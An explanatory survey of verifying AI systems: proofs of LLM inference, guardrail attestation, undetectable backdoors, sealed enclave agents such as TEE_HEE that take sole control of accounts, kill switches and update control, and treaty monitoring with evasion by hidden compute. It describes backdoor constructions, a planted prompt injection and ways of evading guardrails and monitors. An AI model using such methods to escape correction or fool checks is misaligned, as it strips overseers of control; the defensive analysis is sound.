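*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

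The table compares FlashProve and Sable with three older systems. The zkLLM figures are from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkPyTorch figures from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), and the zkGPT figures from *zkComposer* (2026).

| System | Model | Amount of text | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 size | 64 tokens | 148 s | – | – |
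| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | 1 token | 150 s | – | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 220 s for a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s |

FlashProve and Sable each run on a single GPU. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment then covers about 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

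Proving an answer still takes much more computing time than generating it. zkGPT took about 1,560 times as long to prove its 64 tokens as the model took to generate them. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of normal serving. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer-based serving software, so its ratio is not directly comparable to the others. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

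In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and described the overhead as orders of magnitude too high for commercial use with frontier models. FlashProve has since shown that such proofs are feasible for very large models, but a company that proved every reply would still need dozens of times more GPUs. It makes more sense to prove a random sample, or only the replies that matter most.

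The two newest systems, FlashProve and Sable, also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the rule for when to stop. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

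FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol's security. Pogorelec notes that they don't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The software that produces the proofs is not formally verified. If it has a bug, the verifier should still reject false proofs, but the bug could expose the weights.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

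Ordinary AI software computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a GPU, the order depends on the software and on how many requests are processed together. A tiny difference can change one token, and then every token after it.

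Proof systems avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 per cent higher. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. The whole-number versions are still useful, but the proof covers only them, so the provider has to serve one to its customers.

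Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes leaving the normal serving software alone and checking random pieces of its work, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*

With *σ* at one half, 105 checks miss the fault about once in 2^105 attempts. A provider that made 2^64 attempts would have about a 1 in 2^41 chance of success. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work on every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch crude savings such as switching to a cheaper model. Lowering *σ* to a tenth would require 6.6 times as many checks. The full method has so far run on a model with 0.6 billion weights, and one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time.

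Other researchers also use sampling to reduce the computation required. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, the proof is about 3.4 MB, and checking it takes 12 milliseconds. A single check can miss cheating that repeated checks would probably find. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs of randomly chosen layers, including one run on a model with 70 billion weights.

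Even a complete proof does not show that the weights are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) defines such a proof as establishing that a declared architecture, run with the committed weights, gave a particular output for a particular input. Its title refers to "computationally trivial weights". A provider could, for example, advertise an enormous model, commit to weights that are mostly zeros, and still produce a valid proof. The customer needs separate evidence that the published value belongs to a model worth paying for.

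### Running the program again

A verifier who has the program can repeat the computation. Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, applied this to an agent that travels from host to host. Each host signs the agent's state when it leaves and passes on a record of the input the agent received. The next host reruns that session from the same starting state. If it gets a different result, it sends both versions to the owner, who can use the signature to prove which host cheated.

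In Hohl's test with three hosts, one of them untrusted, the agent's journey took 1.3 to 2.2 times as long with this protection. The method cannot detect a host that only reads the agent's secrets or lies about the input. A host can also make the agent buy something, then send on a copy that did not make the purchase. Two consecutive hosts can collude, with the second approving the first's false result. The next host also sees all the input, so a competitor running that host would see a camera seller's offers.

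For language models, the second run also has to allow for floating-point differences. These can be avoided by making every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. Verde, a 2025 system, does this and settles disputes between hosts that report different results. A referee repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where the hosts disagree, then recomputes only that step. Finding one step among a billion takes about 30 comparisons. The method works only if at least one host is honest.

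The alternative is to accept small differences. TOPLOC, also from 2025, has the host record a compact fingerprint of the largest numbers inside the model as it generates text. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and checks that the numbers it gets are close enough to the fingerprint. DiFR can work from the text alone. The verifier uses the same random seed as the host and measures how often, and by how much, the host's tokens differ from its own. DiFR could reliably detect, within 300 tokens, a model whose weights had been shortened to four bits.

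These checks are statistical, so a host can make changes as small as ordinary rounding without being detected. Song also points out that the verifier needs the weights, the full context and the random seed, which a closed model's customers never have. A developer who rents a server has the weights, though. If the host tampers with 1 per cent of replies and the developer reruns 300 chosen at random, the developer has a 95 per cent chance of rerunning at least one altered reply. But the developer would have to see users' prompts, which private inference is supposed to prevent.

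### Answers that carry their own proof

Users can check some answers without knowing where they came from. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check the answer, even if the host altered the program, swapped it for another or guessed.

A computer-checked mathematical proof works in the same way. The author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. A mathematician can verify that proof by running the checker, without trusting Claude, Anthropic or the owner of the servers. This is true for every kind of host, including one who has stolen a chip maker's keys.

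The host can still withhold the answer or, if several would pass, choose the one he prefers. People also have to read the statement that the computer checked. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, but a claim that a piece of software is secure can take pages of definitions, and a mistake in those pages can make a valid proof worthless.

Most requests to an AI system have no such check. The bank can compare ten signed quotes to confirm that the agent's price is the lowest of them, but it cannot confirm that no other shop was cheaper. No formal rule can settle whether the buyer chose the right camera.

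### Proving that a safety filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) addresses a narrower claim. The developer of an AI agent says that a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content, checks every reply. Users can't tell whether this is true because the developer keeps the agent's instructions private.

One system puts an open-source program containing the guardrail in an enclave, and the enclave's measurement covers this program. The developer then loads the private agent into the program, and all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls must pass through it. For each reply, the enclave signs a report that includes a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user compares the measurement with the public code to confirm that the guardrail ran, without seeing the agent.

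Jin and colleagues built this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an ordinary server, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The enclave's server cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent, mainly because the enclave needs more memory. The verifier detected every simulated attack in which the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the report or the reply.

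The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, and the content filter's model both ran outside the enclave. The report shows which services the program called, but users have to trust those services to run the models they advertise.

The paper warns against treating a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. In its tests, the content filter caught only 54 per cent of unsafe material, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. The guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can practise on a private copy until he finds a way past it. He could then give users misleading financial advice along with a valid proof. The private agent might also contain code that attacks the guardrail from inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only written instructions from the developer, not executable code.

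### Testing hidden weights

An attestable audit gives evidence about the model itself. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed the method in 2025. The developer loads the secret weights into an enclave, and the auditor loads the tests, which can also stay secret. A program that both have inspected runs the tests and releases only the scores and a signed report containing hashes of the weights and the tests. If the enclave that later serves the public reports the same hash for its weights, users know they are using the model that was tested.

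Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same job without an enclave. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses. Constantin reports that Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to be able to use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get.

Secret tests are valuable because the developer can't train the model to pass them. But the scores measure only how the model behaved on those tests. The same weights can behave differently with other instructions or tools, which neither the hash nor the scores cover.

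### Backdoors that no test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that whoever trains a classifier can plant a weakness, called a backdoor, that no efficient test will detect.

Suppose a company trains a model that approves or rejects loans for a bank. The company creates a pair of signing keys and builds the public one into the model. The model checks whether the last digits of the numbers in each application form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives its normal answer. With the private key, the company can turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing a few digits that look unimportant.

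To trigger the backdoor, a tester who can only query the model would have to submit a valid signature by chance, which amounts to forging one. The proof therefore assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Even someone who has seen applications that used the backdoor can't create a new one that does.

An inspector who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, so the four researchers gave a second construction, which uses a simple training method called random Fourier features. The company follows the method exactly but tampers with the random numbers it starts from. If a variant of the learning-with-errors problem is hard, nobody can efficiently distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data. A proof that every training step was correct would not reveal the tampering unless it also covered the source of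 the random numbers.

This second result applies to simple models. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended it to larger neural networks and language models by assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. So when an owner obfuscates a model to protect its weights, the customer has reason to worry about what else the obfuscation hides.

Passing an audit therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor, though none of this shows that any model in use has one. Enclave reports and zero-knowledge proofs cannot rule one out either, because the model runs exactly as written even when its backdoor is triggered.

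In 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The user never shows the model the suspicious input, but asks about random inputs and combines the answers to get one for the suspicious input.

For example, suppose the correct answer to any input *x* is 3*x* modulo 101, and the user wants the answer for 20, which might trigger a backdoor. She picks a random number, 57, runs the model on 57 and on 20 + 57 = 77, and gets 70 and 29. Subtracting gives 29 − 70 = −41, which is 60 modulo 101, the correct answer. Each input is random on its own, so whoever planted the backdoor cannot target her input. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, her result is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, and she can repeat the process and take the most common answer.

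The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, regardless of the model's internals. The 2024 proofs cover answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, or to functions with a few dominant wave patterns. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in correct answers to questions in English. A user can reword a prompt before sending it, which may break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but this is unproven.

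## AI agents in enclaves and who can stop them

Checks on an agent's outputs do not show who else can use its accounts, or whether anyone can stop it. Both questions began to matter in practice in 2024, when a chatbot called Truth Terminal attracted a following on Twitter (now X) and came to hold cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes it as running its own account and wallet. But Nous Research, an AI company, wrote that operators had to copy the chatbot's replies and post them by hand, so observers could not tell whether a person was making the decisions.

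### TEE_HEE

On 29 October 2024, Nous Research and Teleport, a project of Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE, an agent meant to be provably independent. Its name is a pun on TEE, the abbreviation for an enclave. The agent's memory, passwords and control program were in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, but its language model ran elsewhere.

Giving the agent sole control of a wallet was easy. The program generated a private key for the Ethereum blockchain inside the enclave and never sent it out. The Twitter account was harder because the developers already knew its password, and they could have reset any new one by email or phone. The agent took over the account in four steps:

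1. The developers gave the program the password to an account at Cock.li, an email provider that does not require a recovery address. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated.
2. It logged in to Twitter through a browser inside the enclave and changed that password too.
3. It linked the Twitter account to the Cock.li address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out all other sessions.
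4. It obtained an access token, which lets software post without the password, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Immediately after changing the password, the program requested an attestation report with the account's name in the report data. The published code requests this report only after the takeover, so a valid report was evidence that the takeover had happened.

Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how outsiders could check the report. Phala supplied Dstack, the framework that ran the virtual machine, so it had an interest in the result. An outsider would check Intel's signature, start the published system image with the same settings and compare the measurements. The report also covered the hash of a settings file that named the exact program. Publishing that file would have exposed secret keys for outside services, so Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof that the file with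 this hash named the published program. The system image was not yet fully reproducible, so people had to inspect the finished image instead of rebuilding it from source.

The report did not cover later posts, so outsiders had to infer that nobody else had the password. Nous Research noted that an agent could instead sign each message with its wallet key.

Several organisations could still interfere with the agent. Twitter ran the login system, so it could suspend the agent's account or give it to someone else, and Cock.li had similar power over the agent's email address. OpenRouter, which passed the agent's requests to a language model, could have altered the replies, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter not to. The machine's operator could not read or edit the program but could switch off the single computer it ran on.

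The program was designed to return control to people after seven days by printing the account's credentials to its debug log. An administrator could then take the account back or pass it to another agent. The announced release of credentials did not include the wallet's key. The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, listed this recovery period but also required the transfer of control to be "technically irreversible". During those seven days, the developers could end the experiment but could not correct the agent's posts.

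They could not control how other people used its fame. Phala reports that 34 minutes after the announcement, someone unconnected with the project created a cryptocurrency called $TEE. Its nominal value reached $45 million.

### Omega and AgenTEE

A commercial agent may depend on one company's model, another's tools and a third's agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that identifies these parts to the user and limits what the agent can do with them.

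If every agent had its own confidential virtual machine, each would take about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server could run only about 500. Omega instead runs many agents in one such machine, which it divides into privilege levels using a feature of AMD's processors. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that starts agents and checks their requests runs at the next, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest. An agent cannot directly reach the network or another agent's memory. The model uses a GPU in confidential mode. Omega keeps each agent's long-term memory in an encrypted log, with a trusted counter that detects whether someone has replaced the log with an older version.

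The user attests the platform once, including the GPU. Omega hashes the model, the agent's code, its policy and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model) when it first loads them. Each result then comes with a report that combines the stored hashes with hashes of the new input and answer. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Later requests can reuse these attestations, so each adds about 0.2 seconds.

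Omega also measures or authenticates outside tools and other agents before its own agent relies on them. It then assumes they behave as expected, but an approved tool may still misbehave. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as the defence against backdoors, but attestation would catch only a swapped model, not a backdoor in the approved one.

Omega's policies give the user more direct control. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and the agent reads a planted instruction to always buy guitars in pairs. A rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second, whatever the model outputs. The user sends a policy with each request, so she can restrict the agent without changing its code.

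In web tasks with an eight-billion-parameter model, each turn on the prototype took 5 to 20 per cent less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for every agent, but 36 per cent more than with ordinary containers, which lack that hardware protection. These figures exclude hashing time, and the prototype lacked the privilege levels meant to separate the agents. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent. That is plausible, but it concerns only speed and does not show that the separation works.

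*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) is a design for agents that run on a user's phone or similar device. The companies that supply the model and the agent want to hide their weights and instructions from the device's operating system, and possibly from a malicious user. AgenTEE puts the agent, the model and outside apps in separate Arm realms. Each company checks an attestation report from its own realm before sending it secrets. The realms then verify one another and exchange messages through shared memory that the operating system cannot read.

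This slowed complete queries by at most 5.15 per cent compared with running the parts as ordinary processes, although the model's own computation slowed by up to 6.57 per cent. Arm's design was not yet available in commercial hardware, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small development board. Planning a trip with a one-billion-weight model took 485 seconds on the board, compared with 462 without protection, though a modern phone should be much faster.

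Both systems leave physical and side-channel attacks out of their threat models. This gap is more serious for AgenTEE, because the person a company wants to keep out may be holding the device.

### Repairing an agent that nobody can alter

Omega and AgenTEE make sure that the approved program is running, but that program may have a fault. A sealed agent can't be repaired if nobody can change it, but if its developer can, outsiders have to trust the developer as well as the code.

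*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a proposal on Flashbots' forum, describes how a developer could abuse the power to update a program in an enclave. He publishes a harmless program and waits until people trust it with private data. He then installs a version that copies the data, and restores the harmless one to remove the evidence. A user who asks for an attestation report before or after the theft sees nothing wrong.

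*Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) addresses this by taking the agent's encryption keys from a separate key service instead of the processor. The service gives keys only to programs whose hashes appear in a public contract on a blockchain, so the developer cannot secretly install a new version. The service runs on several machines, which can either each hold a full copy of the root key, so that any surviving machine can recover it, or split the key, so that a thief has to break into several machines.

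A key service also changes who can stop the agent. Whoever operated TEE_HEE's computer could end the experiment by unplugging the machine. With Dstack, an agent can restart on another machine and decrypt its old data there, so the people who control the list of approved programs have more power than any one host. Even they may not be able to stop an agent immediately, because a program that is already running may have its keys in memory.

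| Method | Who can change the agent | When someone can repair a fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Nobody | Never | The fault remains for as long as the agent runs |
| Delayed public updates | The developer or an approving body | After the delay | Attackers can study the repair before it takes effect |
| Several key holders | Any large enough group of them | Once enough have signed | Some may collude, and others may be unavailable |
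| Expiry date | Whoever takes over or renews the agent | At expiry | The agent may rely on a false clock |

Fixed code gives an agent the most independence. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites the example of The DAO, a faulty program on Ethereum. To halt it in 2016, people had to change the rules of the entire network, and the change was contested. A language model with fixed code can also respond to new inputs in ways that nobody saw in testing.

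Delaying updates gives users time to inspect new code and withdraw their data or money. In Phala's documented procedure, the developer registers the new program's measurements on a blockchain, then must wait for both approval and the end of a fixed delay before installing it. But if the update repairs a serious flaw, the delay also gives attackers time to find and exploit that flaw. A trading agent such as VeriTrade could lose a lot of money in a week.

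Requiring several people to approve updates avoids dependence on one developer. If an update needs *t* signatures from *n* people, *t* dishonest signers can approve a harmful one, and *n* − *t* + 1 absent or unwilling signers can block a useful one. With five signers and a threshold of three, it takes three people to do either. Raising the threshold to four makes collusion harder, but then two absent or unwilling signers can block an urgent repair.

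The signers also have to know what they are approving. Lit Protocol, which runs a key-management network, points out that signers see only a 32-byte hash, and that approving it without checking would make their approval pointless. Its signers are supposed to confirm that the hash belongs to a program built from reviewed public code.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns rules built into AI chips, suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update. An agent's owners could apply the same idea by letting any two of five signers pause the agent but requiring four to approve new code. The rule for choosing signers needs at least as much protection as the code, because a single change to that rule could change who approves every later update.

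*TeeDAO* (2026) applies a similar idea to the hardware. A committee made up of different types of enclaves holds shares of the secrets. When a manufacturer reports a flaw, the committee can remove machines with the affected version and readmit them after a repair. This protects the secrets from a flaw in one type of enclave, as long as the other types hold enough shares.

An expiry date on an agent's permission to run limits the damage from a fault even if nobody notices it, provided that a bank or key service enforces the date. Whoever can renew the permission can also stop the agent by refusing. A shorter renewal period lets new rules take effect sooner but makes the agent depend more on whoever renews it.

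The camera buyer does not need to update her agent, because it can expire tonight and she can write a better one tomorrow. An agent that manages other people's savings for years needs a quick way to be paused and a slower, public way to be updated.

### Why developers seal their agents

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people, mostly developers and founders, with experience deploying agents on blockchains or in enclaves. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They also analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum conference.

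Trust was the main motive. Several participants distrusted human managers and large companies more than they distrusted AI. One said that investors trust these agents because no person holds the private keys, so no one can suddenly sell everything. Others valued public records of an agent's payments. Another participant liked the convenience: "No one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction."

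The same people worried about giving control to language models that make mistakes. In the Spore.fun experiment, people flooded an agent's Twitter feed with messages until it treated a particular cryptocurrency as its own. An enclave does not prevent such false inputs. Another participant compared the risks to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database".

Views differed on how to stop an agent. Some people wanted human "counsellors" who could veto unusual actions. Spore.fun had an automatic switch that shut an agent down if its market value fell for two weeks, but this would not have stopped a popular agent that harmed people. Hu and colleagues write that without a kill switch, nobody can intervene when the model goes wrong, but with one, users must again trust the person who controls it.

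For now, this dilemma is less severe than the word "unstoppable" suggests. One participant said most agents stop working when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to a model. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that responsibility for a sealed agent is spread among model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom can stop it. That may become true of an agent that can switch between many suppliers, but TEE_HEE depended on one computer and one model service. Another participant's team accepted legal responsibility for its agent because it could still turn the agent off.

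The study helps readers understand the people who build these agents, but it does not show how common their views are. Hu and colleagues recruited many participants through referrals from earlier ones. They also left wider groups of stakeholders to later work, and people harmed by an agent might care much more about stopping it than its builders do.

### Monitoring AI under agreements between rivals

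In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers whether enclaves could help rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement to restrict dangerous AI. The analysis came from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed such a treaty.

Suppose an agreement allows data centres to run only approved models behind safety filters. If the data centres ran an approved program in enclaves, an inspector could check compliance without the mass surveillance of reading users' conversations. The program would send every request through the filters and add a summary of the work to a log that nobody could alter without being detected. The inspector would check the attestation reports and the program's code. The same method could show that a government was not using AI to spy on its own citizens.

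Gloria Z argues that companies already have a commercial reason to build much of this, because private inference services need attestation and public logs to attract customers. An agreement could reuse both. Enclaves also slow a model down far less than zero-knowledge proofs do.

The first objection is that the host is now a state, with engineers and intelligence services that can physically attack the chips. The state may also have influence over a domestic manufacturer that holds the keys for certifying reports.

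Genuine reports would not settle the matter either, because each covers only one virtual machine. The host could run the approved program in one and a forbidden program in another. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the host hides 1 per cent of that capacity, it has

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

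At that speed, it would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. The host might also have chips in an undeclared building.

Inspectors would therefore need other evidence of how much computing takes place. They could measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic, which differ between training a model and running one. They could also send a GPU a surprise calculation that requires the approved model's weights. If the GPU had a different model loaded, it could not return the result in time. Finally, they could repeat a random sample of the declared work inside enclaves. A cheating state would have to make all these results agree. Counters inside the chips would give more precise figures, but they can leak users' secrets.

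Several parties could each hold a key that the reports require, so that no single manufacturer could forge one. A chip could also derive its key from tiny physical differences that arise during manufacture, so the maker would not have to install one. Gloria Z is most hopeful about open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which rivals can inspect. But rivals would still need to know that the factory had followed the design.

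Gloria Z calls the security problems "numerous and fixable", but thinks manufacturers' control of the keys and the detection of hidden computing are harder problems. Even the fixable ones will take time, since some fixes require new chips. Until those chips exist, rival states would be unwise to accept attestation reports without the other evidence.

The states would also have to agree on who could change the rules or stop the machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that need regular licence renewals and accept new rules only with several parties' signatures. If renewal required every state's signature, a state that caught its rival cheating could refuse to sign and let the licences on the rival's chips expire. It could do the same in a trade dispute, so a state might refuse to install such chips.
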